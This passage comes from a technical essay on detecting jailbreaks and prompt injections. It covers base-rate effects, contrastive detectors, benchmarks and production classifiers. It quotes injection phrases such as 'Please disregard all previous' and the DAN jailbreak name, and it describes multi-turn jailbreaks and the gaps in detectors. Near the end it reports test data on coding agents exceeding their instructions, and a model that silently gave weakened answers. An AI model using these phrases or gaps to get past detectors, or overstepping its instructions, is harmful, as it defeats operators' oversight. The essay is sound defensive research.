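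In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, Stamp (2022) trained classifiers to recognise commands that misuse legitimate Windows programs, for example by making a certificate manager download a malicious file. The classifiers averaged 99.8% precision and 99.0% recall on test data. In a virtual machine, the system detected all 83 malicious commands, some of which came from its training data, while Windows Defender detected 8.

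Stamp then ran the system on a live stream of commands from many client machines. It produced far more false positives than expected, though the paper gives no count. Stamp attributed this to the base-rate fallacy, since malicious commands are a tiny share of all commands. The test scores are consistent with that explanation. Stamp had balanced the data with synthetic malicious examples. If half the test inputs were malicious, the average scores imply an FPR of about 0.24%. At that rate, if one command in 100,000 were malicious, only about 0.4% of alarms would be real.

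A low base rate explains why most alarms are false, but not how many false alarms there are. That number is roughly the FPR times the number of commands, and it hardly changes whether attacks are rare or very rare. If Stamp had found more false alarms than the test FPR times the live volume, the likelier cause would be benign shift. Without the counts, a reader can't tell whether this happened. Stamp's classifiers were trained on malicious examples, so the case shows the difficulty of detecting rare attacks in general but doesn't measure the error rate of a benign-only detector. Stamp recommended that such systems either raise no direct alerts or filter them first, for example with a list of approved commands.

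### Attack rates in real traffic

The base rate of one in a thousand is an assumption, and evidence for any particular value is thin. Developers of chat models can measure how often their detectors flag requests, but that is not the attack rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, compares several systems by their refusal rates on production traffic in the first week after deployment. A refusal rate combines caught attacks with false alarms:

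*q = π TPR + (1 − π) FPR*

where *q* is the share of all inputs that the detector flags. A flag rate of 0.5% could come from a service with no attacks and an FPR of 0.5%, or from one where 0.5% of requests are attacks and the detector makes no mistakes. It does set a limit, since caught attacks can't exceed 0.5% of traffic.

When traffic is public, outsiders can try to count the attacks in it. Moltbook, for example, is a Reddit-like social network where AI agents write the posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) collected 228,684 Moltbook posts from more than 39,500 accounts over 17 days, used a language model to classify harmful content, and had people review the high-risk samples. Harmful content is a broader category than prompt injection, so even an exact count of it would not give the base rate for an injection detector.

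*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) looked specifically for injections by searching Moltbook posts and comments for keywords. It reports that 18.85% of a first collection and 10.07% of a larger one were injections. The first percentage does not match the paper's counts, since 4,209 flagged items out of 47,735 is 8.8%. The categories also include promotional material, which many researchers would not call an injection.

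Keane found a rate of 0.5% on Clawk, another platform for agents, and attributes the twentyfold difference to platform design. Differences in vocabulary or post length could also contribute, since a longer post is more likely to contain a keyword by chance. Even if every match were an attack, the rate on a social network for agents would be a poor guide to the rate on a service where people ask for help with homework or recipes.

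The base rate also depends on whether a developer counts conversations or messages. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, each conversation has 20 messages, and only one message in an attack contains the jailbreak. The base rate is then one in 1,000 per conversation but one in 20,000 per message. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% per message, precision would be about 0.5%. A developer who mistakenly used the base rate per conversation would expect a precision of 8.7%.

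### How false positives inflate a measured attack rate

Keyword counts such as Keane's treat every flagged item as an attack. In the million-request example, this would give an attack rate of 1.094%, about eleven times the true 0.1%.

If the detector's error rates are known, solving the equation for *q* gives an estimate of the base rate:

*π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)*

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here it gives (1.094% − 1%) / (95% − 1%), which is 0.1%.

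When the base rate is far below the FPR, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the FPR causes a large error in the estimate. Suppose the detector flags 1.094% of requests and the developer believes the FPR is 0.9%. The estimated base rate is then 0.21%, twice the true value. If the developer believes the FPR is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. To estimate the base rate to within about a tenth of its value, the developer would need to know the FPR to within about 0.01 percentage points, which takes roughly 3.8 million benign test inputs from the same mix of traffic as the live requests. Even then, benign shift would make the estimate wrong, because the correction would count a new group of harmless users as attackers.

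The developer of a benign-only detector also can't measure its TPR without attack examples, and those examples may not resemble the attacks in the traffic.

Labelling a random sample of flagged requests by hand avoids some of these difficulties. If 43 of 500 flagged requests turn out to be attacks, precision is about 8.6%. Caught attacks then make up about 8.6% of the 1.094% of requests that are flagged, or 0.094% of all requests. This calculation doesn't require the FPR, but it underestimates the base rate because it leaves out missed attacks, which are hard to sample. With one attack per 19,800 passed requests, a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would probably find none. The manual review in *When Agents Talk* has the same limit to the extent that it covers only high-risk samples.

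*The Substring Trap*, an interactive page on Keane's website, shows how much false alarms can inflate a detection rate. It describes a scan of AI-agent posts that searched 207,391 items for 56 keywords and flagged 9.87% of them as prompt injections. The scanner matched letters anywhere in the text, so the keyword "DAN", the name of a well-known jailbreak, also matched words such as "redundant" and "dangerous". After the author restricted the scanner to whole words and matched some keywords only in capitals, the rate fell to 1.48%.

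The error is easy to verify, so the example is a valid case of false positives inflating a measured rate. The exact size of the correction is less certain, because a fall from 9.87% to 1.48% implies that about 17,400 items lost their flags, but the page lists only 10,176 false positives.

The new figures aren't measured attack rates either. The page gives 1.48% as an upper bound because an agent discussing an injection can use the same words as one attempting it. Its lower bound is 0.083%, the share that matched high-confidence phrases. But neither count includes injections that use none of the 56 keywords, so the true rate could exceed 1.48%. It could also be below 0.083% if some of the high-confidence matches were harmless. Nobody had labelled a sample by hand to check. Keane's earlier paper also relied heavily on matches for "DAN", so the same error may have inflated its rate of 10.07%.

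### Attacks that cluster by user and time

An average base rate can mislead even if it is accurate. Suppose the service with a million requests a day receives 30,000 attacks in a 30-day month, or one per thousand requests. One group sends 24,000 of them on a single day, and the others arrive at a steady 200 a day. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, the alarms would be:

| | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
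|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 190 | 9,998 | 1.9% |
| Day of the campaign | 22,990 | 9,758 | 70.2% |
| Monthly average | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |

The average of one real alarm in twelve does not match any of the 30 days. On an ordinary day only about one alarm in 54 is real, so a reviewer who expected the average rate might stop paying attention before the campaign begins.

Public data suggest that attacks cluster by user. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* says that a single malicious actor was behind most of the prompt injection researchers observed on the platform. Keane attributes 27% of the flagged items in the first collection to one account, but only 3.1% in the larger one. The smaller share is doubtful because the paper describes the larger collection as an expansion of the first, and the 1,137 items the account had already contributed would alone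 make up 8.2% of the larger total. Both shares also depend on keyword matches. Still, if one account can produce a quarter of the apparent attacks, a sample taken while it is active will give a very different base rate from one taken a week later.

Clustering also makes a large sample less informative. A thousand attacks from one account are closer to a single observation than to a thousand, so a margin of error that treats them as independent will be much too narrow. A developer can instead compute the base rate separately for each day and account and report how much it varies.

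Clustering can also help the defender, because an attacker who keeps trying leaves several alarms in one account. When counting attack attempts by hired testers, *Constitutional Classifiers++* includes only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. If a detector flags each message from a harmless user independently with a probability of 1%, only about one in 1,900 such users sending 100 messages would have more than 5% flagged. A persistent attacker almost certainly would.

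This looks easy only because it assumes that a user's false alarms are independent. If the detector flags 60% of questions about medical scans, nearly every radiologist would exceed the limit too. Counting alarms by user filters out scattered false alarms, but it can't distinguish an attacker from a harmless user whose whole subject is unfamiliar to the detector. The base rate among users also matters. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that when hackers are a small share of users, someone flagged by a good detector may still be more likely to be a normal user than a hacker.

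## Adding attack examples to the training data

A detector trained only on benign inputs can score a radiologist's question and a jailbreak as equally unusual, because its training data contains only harmless inputs. If the developer has examples of attacks and trains on those as well, the detector can learn which unusual inputs resemble attacks, but its performance then depends on which attacks the developer happened to collect.

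### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure is a technique from research on OOD detection. The developer trains the detector on normal inputs and on a set of abnormal ones, called outliers, so that it learns to score the outliers higher. For an autoencoder, training could minimise

*average of s(z) over benign inputs + λ × average of max(0, m − s(z′)) over outliers*

where *s* is the reconstruction error, *m* is a target for the outliers' errors and *λ* sets how much the outliers count. The first average lowers the scores of benign inputs, and the second raises the scores of outliers until they reach *m*. If *m* is 1, an outlier with an error of 0.3 contributes 0.7 to the second average, and an outlier with an error of 1.2 contributes nothing.

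Outliers can be any data unlike the normal class, but attacks are the useful choice for a prompt detector. If the outliers were medical scans, the detector would learn to flag benign prompts from radiologists. With a sample of real attacks, the developer no longer has to assume that attacks are spread evenly.

Liang and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind in Learning to Detect, and it improved detection of some attacks but worsened detection of others. Neither average in the objective includes unfamiliar harmless inputs, so nothing in training stops the detector from scoring a medical scan as high as a jailbreak.

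### Distance to benign data minus distance to malicious data

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* addresses this gap by measuring two distances and subtracting one from the other. In its Mahalanobis version, MCD, the developer fits a separate Gaussian to each training data set, benign or malicious. The score is

*s(z) = min D(z, benign sets) − min D(z, malicious sets)*

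where *D* is the Mahalanobis distance and each minimum picks the closest data set of that kind. The nearest-neighbour version, KCD, subtracts the distance to the 50th-nearest malicious example from the distance to the 50th-nearest benign one. In both versions, a high score means that the input is closer to known attacks than to known harmless inputs.

An invented example shows why this can help with unfamiliar inputs:

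| Input | Distance to benign data | Distance to malicious data | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| Jailbreak | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Question about a medical scan | 12 | 13 | −1 |

A benign-only detector uses only the distance to the benign data, so it ranks the medical question as the most anomalous of the three. The contrastive score ranks the jailbreak highest, because the medical question is far from both the benign and the malicious data and its two distances nearly cancel. This cancellation isn't guaranteed. If the medical question were at a distance of 10 from the malicious data, its score would be 2, and a detector with a threshold of 0 would flag it.

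Hua and colleagues justify the subtraction as an approximation to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the quantity that gives the best possible detector at any fixed FPR. For one benign and one malicious Gaussian, that logarithm is

*log Λ = ½ (D_benign² − D_malicious²) + ½ log(|Σ_benign| / |Σ_malicious|)*

where |*Σ*| is the determinant of a covariance matrix. MCD leaves out the last term and doesn't square the distances. The paper claims that its score is still monotonically related to the likelihood ratio, meaning that both put inputs in the same order, but this is not true in general. Suppose the two determinants are equal and a scan lies at distances of 15 and 13. Its log ratio is 28, slightly above the jailbreak's 27.5, although its contrastive score is only 2 and the jailbreak's is 5.

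Departing from the exact formula by leaving the distances unsquared may even be useful, because squaring magnifies small differences between large distances, and a Gaussian fitted to a few hundred inputs is least reliable far from its centre. The contrastive score is therefore better understood as a sensible heuristic than as the optimal test, and its value has to be tested experimentally.

### Choosing a layer and learning a projection

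Both versions use the protected model's hidden states. Hua and colleagues ranked the layers by how well they separated 100 matched pairs of harmless and harmful prompts, averaging three measures after putting them on a common scale:

- the width of the gap that a linear classifier can leave between the two classes
- the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the other class
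- the distance between the two class averages, divided by the typical distance within a class

For example, a prompt with an average distance of 2 to its own class and 5 to the other class has a silhouette score of (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6. On LLaVA, layers 14 to 16 of 32 had the highest combined scores, and across all layers the combined score correlated with detection performance at above 0.8. The careful pairing was not essential, since with 100 random prompts each from Alpaca and AdvBench, the top layers were 17, 19 and 20, close to the range where detection worked best.

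A small neural network then reduces the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state to 256. Its training objective has two parts. The first pushes the averages of benign and malicious inputs apart, up to a set margin. The second pulls inputs from the same data set together and pushes inputs from different data sets apart. The second part improved detection on the paper's benchmark, which mostly uses new data sets, although it seems risky to train the network to recognise data sets, since that shortcut inflates many test results. The AUROC of MCD on LLaVA was 0.988 with both parts, 0.924 without the second and 0.906 without the first. Hua and colleagues suggest that attacks stand out more when the network preserves the variety among benign sources.

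Their experiments with clustering support that idea. When they let an algorithm find the groups instead of using one Gaussian per data set, the best arrangement had eight benign groups and only one malicious group. They left it out of their main results because they had found it using the test data.

### A benchmark with new sources and a new attack type

Hua and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 benign inputs from Alpaca, MM-Vet and OpenAssistant, a collection of chat conversations, and 1,000 malicious inputs from AdvBench, JailBreakV-28K and a set of jailbreaks posted online. The test inputs came almost entirely from other sources. The benign ones included photographs with questions from VizWiz and prompts from XSTest that sound alarming but are harmless. JailBreakV-28K supplied both training and test inputs, but the training data included two of its attack types and the test data included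 only the third, FigStep.

The cleanest comparison is between two versions of JailDAM. Hua and colleagues trained the original detector's autoencoder on the benign inputs, then trained an identical autoencoder on the malicious inputs. The new score was the first autoencoder's reconstruction error minus the second's, so it was high for inputs that only the second could reconstruct well. The table shows both versions of JailDAM, followed by KCD and MCD on three vision-language models. The KCD and MCD rates are averages over 20 training runs, at the layer with the lowest average FPR.

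| Detector | Hidden states or encoder | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, benign only | CLIP | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM, two autoencoders | CLIP | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| KCD | LLaVA | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | LLaVA | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| KCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| MCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| KCD | InternVL3 | 0.926 | 97.5% | 15.5% |
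| MCD | InternVL3 | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |

Adding malicious examples to the training data clearly improved JailDAM's ranking of inputs. At the chosen thresholds, the detector caught more attacks, but its false alarm rate fell only slightly, and it still flagged about a quarter of harmless inputs. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms further in exchange for some of the additional attacks caught, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

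Even the lowest average FPR in the table, 10.1%, is far too high for real traffic. At one attack per thousand requests, precision would be about 0.9%. As with MCD, the FPR varied greatly between training runs, and the best run had 1.7%. Adding attacks to the training data doesn't stop a shift in benign inputs from raising the FPR at a given threshold.

Hua and colleagues don't report results on this benchmark for a benign-only Mahalanobis score on LLaVA's hidden states, which did very well on the easier test modelled on JailDAM's. Without that comparison, the advantage of KCD and MCD over JailDAM can't be separated into the effects of malicious examples, hidden states and the learned projection. Only the two JailDAM rows isolate the effect of the malicious examples. The paper also gives no separate detection rate for FigStep, the attack type left out of training, which supplied 150 of the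 attacks. The averages therefore don't show how well the detectors handled it.

### Attacks that resemble ordinary conversation

Both contrastive detectors failed on SafeMTData, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks in which each request looks harmless and the conversation gradually becomes malicious. With no such conversations in the training data, accuracy on 100 of them was 11.2%. The attacks lie close to the benign data, so they receive low scores. A benign-only detector would have the same difficulty because it also relies on distance from benign data.

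When Hua and colleagues added 5 to 10 SafeMTData examples to the training data, performance rose sharply and the detectors remained reliable on the original test. The researchers explain this with a bound on the number of examples needed to estimate a group of attacks. The bound grows with the number of independent directions in which the group varies, so a group that varies in only two directions needs few examples. However, the bound is about 44 times an unknown constant, which the researchers inferred from the results to be 0.1 to 0.3 instead of measuring it.

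The quick improvement is encouraging for a developer who has just discovered a new attack. But the added examples and the test examples came from the same collection, so the detector may have learned that collection's style. The experiment doesn't show whether five examples of one multi-turn method would help the detector catch another. KCD's score uses the 50th-nearest malicious example, so the new examples can't have helped simply by being close neighbours. Retraining the projection presumably moved the multi-turn attacks closer to other malicious inputs.

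### Harmless prompts about security

Classifiers trained on attacks can be nearly perfect on familiar data and still flag harmless prompts that share the attacks' vocabulary. *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark by Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim, measures this for prompt injection in text. They trained three classifiers on 27,093 prompts, about half of them injections. One used word frequencies, and the others were fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT and DeBERTa. DeBERTa had the highest F1 score on held-out data, 0.988.

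They then tested the classifiers on 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. Of these, 872 came from public collections, and the researchers wrote the other 600 to resemble injections. Two annotators independently labelled a sample of 200 and disagreed only once about whether a prompt was benign. The table gives the FPR at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over five training runs:

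| Harmless prompts | Word frequencies | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out prompts | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| External, security-related | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
| Written for the test | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |

The researchers selected these prompts to provoke false alarms, so 31.4% is not an estimate of the FPR on ordinary traffic. But they chose the external prompts by topic, without checking whether any detector flagged them, and a service that answers many questions about computer security could receive similar ones.

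Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In one run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the hard prompts a score of at least 0.9, which places them among the clearest attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold in all five runs, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the external prompts. For DeBERTa, the lowest external false positive rate with F1 at 0.95 or above averaged 22.6%.

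Shire and Kim tried to reduce false alarms by retraining both neural classifiers with 419 added harmless prompts that resemble attacks. DeBERTa's FPR on the prompts written for the test fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the external prompts it stayed at about 31%. DistilBERT's fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the external ones, though the external drop could be due to chance. Using 100, 200 or 300 added prompts made no consistent difference on the external set. The added prompts taught the classifiers to accept one style of security question, without clearly improving results on questions from elsewhere. Nobody has tested whether examples drawn from the external sources would work better.

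The error rate varied widely between types of prompt. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of external prompts that contained an explicit instruction such as "act as", compared with 24.7% of the rest. It also flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but only 4.7% of those from Dolly, a collection of written instructions. The benign training data included rewritten prompts from Dolly but none from LMSYS. This may explain part of the difference, though the prompts from the two sources also differ in form and subject.

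Training on attacks does not always lead to a high FPR on external security questions; the result depends on the training data. ProtectAI's classifier, which was not trained on this benchmark, flagged only 8.3% of the external prompts, though it flagged 41.0% of the written ones and missed 14.2% of ordinary injections.

The classifiers also did poorly on some types of attack. DistilBERT caught at least 96% of each of the six familiar injection types, but only 43.5% of injections phrased in programming vocabulary. Its FPR on harmless code was only 2.9%, so a developer who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the missed attacks.

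*PIDS-Bench* also calculates precision at different ratios of benign inputs to attacks. DeBERTa's precision falls from 0.893 at 90:10 to 0.431 at 99:1 and 0.070 at 999:1. These values correspond to an FPR of about 1.3%, close to the rate on ordinary prompts, so they don't include the effect of the hard prompts. If 2% of benign traffic resembled the external prompts, the overall FPR would be about 1.9%, and precision at 999:1 would fall to about 0.049.

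### Training for a low false-positive rate

PromptShield, a benchmark and detector by Jacob and colleagues, shows how much carefully chosen training data can improve detection at low FPRs. It divides inputs into chat messages and inputs assembled by an application. It treats chat messages as benign by definition, because a user who writes directly to a model has no application prompt to subvert. A detector run by a model provider must handle both kinds of input, so the training data include both.

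Most of the injections are harmless inputs with instructions inserted. Some attacks add a new instruction at the end, some first tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and some supply a fake answer so that the original task appears finished. Because many attacks and benign inputs come from the same underlying data sets, a classifier gains less from recognising the source. The training and test halves use different data sets and different linking phrases, such as "Please disregard all previous" in one and "Oh, never mind" in the other.

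Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on 20,000 examples and tested them on about 24,000. The TPR at three false-positive rates was:

| Model | AUROC | 1% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
| FLAN-T5-base, 223 million | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

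The Llama version is a large improvement over the best earlier detector in the comparison, which caught 9.4% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%. At one attack per thousand inputs, the Llama version's precision would be about 40% at that FPR, compared with 8.7% at an FPR of 1%, but it would miss about a third of the attacks at the lower FPR.

More training data improved detection, but the gains shrank. At an FPR of 0.1%, the Llama version caught 28.1% of attacks with 1,000 training examples, 60.1% with 5,000, and 65.3% with 20,000. Including chat messages in the training data reduced false alarms on chat messages in the test, but it also reduced the share of injections caught from 70.9% to 53.7% when thresholds were set for an FPR of 0.05% on application inputs.

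The results are somewhat optimistic because Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data. The training and test data also share attack templates, and the benchmark leaves out long conversations, tool calls, and computed attacks such as GCG. The 65.3% therefore applies to attacks that insert an instruction into new text using templates seen in training.

Comparing the two DeBERTa classifiers shows how much the choice of test prompts matters. At an FPR of 1%, DeBERTa caught 98.4% of injections in *PIDS-Bench*, where the test prompts came from the training sources, and 43.2% in PromptShield, where they came from different data sets. The training data and attacks also differed, so the source of the test prompts may not explain the whole gap.

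### What a classifier learns from a collection of attacks

Fomin measured the effect of the source by leaving whole data sets out of training. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. For individual data sets, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points, so a developer can't apply one correction to every published score.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Fomin broke the activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature has a weight in the classifier. Its retention is

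*r = min over data sets i of (weight without data set i / weight with all data sets)*

Suppose a feature that responds to email formatting has a weight of −2 when the training data include a collection of harmless company emails, and −0.3 when they don't. Its retention is at most 0.15, so most of its influence came from that collection. A negative retention means that the feature switches from evidence of safety to evidence of an attack, or the reverse. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features depended on particular data sets in this way.

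Despite these shortcuts, the classifiers did better than several production detectors at the same FPR on injections hidden in outside content. But a developer who adds attack examples also adds whatever else distinguishes them from the benign examples, such as their length or layout. Pairing attacks with benign inputs from the same source, as PromptShield does, removes some of these differences from the training data.

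### New attacks and new harmless inputs

A developer with reliable attack examples has good reason to use them, since even a few may correct a specific failure. But they can't replace broader benign data. If most of the false alarms come from radiologists' questions, adding a thousand ordinary questions about scans will probably help more than adding the same number of jailbreaks.

Contrastive scoring can also miss new kinds of attack that a benign-only detector would flag. In the invented example, the medical question had distances of 12 and 13 and a score of −1. A new kind of attack could lie at the same distances and would get the same score. The benign-only detector would flag both inputs, and the contrastive detector would pass both. No threshold or combination of the two distances can separate them, so the developer needs either other evidence or a response that is acceptable when a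 flagged input is harmless.

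## Deciding what an alarm should trigger

A detector trained only on benign inputs can be useful even when most of its alarms are false, if the response they trigger causes harmless users little trouble compared with the damage it prevents.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that an input is an attack, given its anomaly score. Let *C_false* be the cost of a needless intervention and *C_missed* the cost of a missed attack. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) *C_false*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p C_missed*. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

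*p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)*

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a needless intervention, the developer should intervene whenever *p* is above 1%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general form of this rule and notes that it can be best to act as if the less probable case were true. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

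The rule assumes that intervening always stops the attack. If intervening stops only a share *e* of attacks, *e* × *C_missed* replaces *C_missed*, because the other attacks do their damage whether or not anyone intervenes.

The harm from a wrong decision also varies between inputs. An injection can do more damage through an agent that can transfer money than through one that can only read a calendar, so the same score can justify different responses. *Cost Factors and Metrics*, part of a paper on intrusion detection, separates the damage an attack does from the burden of acting on an alarm. A leaked password and a delayed answer have no common unit, so the developer has to decide roughly how many delayed answers are as bad as one leaked password.

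### From a score to a probability

A benign-only score doesn't supply *p*. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an attack at score *s* are

*p / (1 − p) = (π / (1 − π)) × p(s | attack) / p(s | benign)*

where *π* is the base rate. Benign data provide only *p(s | benign)*. The developer still needs the base rate and some evidence of how attacks score.

Precision averages over all flagged inputs, so it cannot substitute for *p*. In the earlier example of a million requests with 1,000 attacks, the detector raised 10,940 alarms, of which 8.7% were real. Suppose the 1,940 highest-scoring alarms include 800 attacks and the other 9,000 include 150. The probability of an attack is then about 41% in the first group and 1.7% in the second. If the cost rule requires at least 5%, the developer should intervene only in the first group, even though the average for all alarms is 8.7%. Labelling a sample of alarms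 from each range of scores would reveal this difference.

Any probability output by a classifier trained on attacks reflects the share of attacks in its training data. Elkan shows how to correct it for a new base rate. If half the training examples were attacks, an output of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. At one attack per thousand inputs, the odds fall to 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%. The correction assumes that the output was accurate for the training mix and that only the base rate has changed, so it fails under benign shift.

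### What each response costs

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Block the input | No answer | Stops this attempt |
| Ask for confirmation | An interruption | Stops it if the user notices the danger |
| Limit the agent's tools | Some tasks fail | Prevents actions but not harmful answers |
| Use a slower classifier | A delay | Stops it if the classifier agrees |
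| Ask a human reviewer | A longer delay and less privacy | Stops it if the review comes first |
| Log the input | Less privacy | Leaves evidence but doesn't stop it |

**Blocking** makes sense at a low probability of attack only if a missed attack would be very harmful. Anthropic used this reasoning when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic also made each false positive less disruptive by sending blocked queries to a less capable model, so most harmless users could still get an answer.

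If a false alarm triggers a weaker answer, it does more harm when the user doesn't know, because they can't appeal or look elsewhere and may rely on a bad answer. Fortune (2026) reported that, for one category of request, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that users will see a notice whenever another model takes over.

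**Asking for confirmation** becomes less effective as people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

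These are the developer's own figures, and the testers may have been less careful because their own files weren't at risk. They also saw routine requests throughout the session, so people might pay more attention to a detector that asked only after rare alarms. But if confirmation stops 13.6% of attacks and a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an interruption, asking for confirmation is justified only when the probability of an attack is at least about 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for a response that always works.

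**Limiting tools** suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. An agent that has read a flagged web page could still summarise it but not send email until the user starts a new task. A false alarm then matters only if the task needs email. For a jailbreak, the answer itself may be harmful, so removing tools may not help.

An agent can also continue with a warning or try another method. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that adds a warning to suspicious tool output, and a separate classifier that blocks dangerous actions. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method, and a person takes over after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total. Anthropic says a false positive usually leads to one retry. If every block ended the session instead, an FPR of 0.4% per action would wrongly end about 9.5% of sessions with 25 checked actions, assuming independent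 checks.

If an alarm triggers **a slower classifier**, many false alarms cause only delays, but the same people may be delayed repeatedly. OpenAI runs extra checks on some requests to its GPT-5.6 models about biology or cybersecurity. If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky, the checks can temporarily apply to every request from that account, so a biologist doing harmless work could face delays even when asking for a recipe.

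**Human review** is hard to scale. Reviewing a day's 10,940 alarms would take about 912 hours at 12 alerts an hour, the rate Erbacher assumed for network analysts. Few chat users would wait for a reviewer, so reviewers are more useful for checking samples and deciding appeals.

**Logging** does the least harm per false alarm, apart from the loss of privacy. It suits a new benign-only detector because the developer can measure precision before the alarms affect anyone. It is a poor choice when a single missed attack could do irreversible damage.

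### A second check on flagged inputs

Suppose a second classifier examines every input that the first detector flags. Among these inputs, it confirms 90% of attacks and 2% of benign requests. For the million-request example, the numbers are:

| | Attacks | Benign requests | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
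| Confirmed by the second stage | 855 | 200 | 81.0% |

The second classifier runs on only 1.1% of requests, so it can be much slower and use much more compute per request than the first. People reviewing at the same speed would need about 88 hours to examine the remaining alarms.

The second stage misses another 95 attacks and removes about 9,790 false alarms. Using it therefore causes less total harm than blocking everything the first stage flags, provided a missed attack is less than about 103 times as harmful as a needless block. If a missed attack is more harmful than that, the developer should lower the second threshold or use another response.

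The 2% false positive rate has to be measured on benign inputs that the first stage flagged. A second classifier with an FPR of 2% on ordinary traffic may have a much higher FPR on these inputs, because they are unusual. Suppose 3,000 of the 9,990 false alarms are questions about medical scans. If the second classifier flags half of those and 2% of the rest, about 1,640 false alarms remain and precision is 34%. If it flags all 9,990, precision is 7.9%, slightly lower than with the first stage alone, because the second stage misses some of the attacks that the first stage caught.

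Even a weak correlation between the two stages' errors can greatly increase the share of benign requests that both flag. Suppose the stages have FPRs of 1% and 2% on all benign traffic. If their errors are independent, both will flag 0.02% of benign requests. If their verdicts on benign requests have a correlation of 0.1, both will flag about 0.16%, eight times as many.

Two benign-only detectors fitted to the same data are likely to share errors, because any kind of input missing from the data is unfamiliar to both. A classifier trained with examples of attacks is a better second stage, since it may correctly classify a scan that is unusual but harmless. The developer can check whether the two stages share errors by running the second stage on the first stage's false alarms, separately for each kind of input.

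A second stage can reduce false alarms even when it reads the same inputs as the first. In Claude Code, both stages of the action classifier read the same user messages and tool calls. The first gives an immediate yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the second stage reduced the FPR from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few examples, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also concerned agents overstepping on their own, so it doesn't measure how well two stages detect jailbreaks.

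### Refusal rates in production

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which target a few severe dangers such as chemical weapons, show what trained classifiers can achieve in a large service. All the rates below are Anthropic's own figures.

A prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations and required 23.7% more computation. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, it blocked 3.4% in addition to those the model had already refused.

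*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses two stages to reduce computation. A linear probe, a simple classifier on the protected model's activations, checks every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model. The developers ran the system on live traffic for a month without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

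The paper compares four designs:

| System | Production refusal rate | Relative computing overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe followed by a language model | 0.050% | 3.5 |

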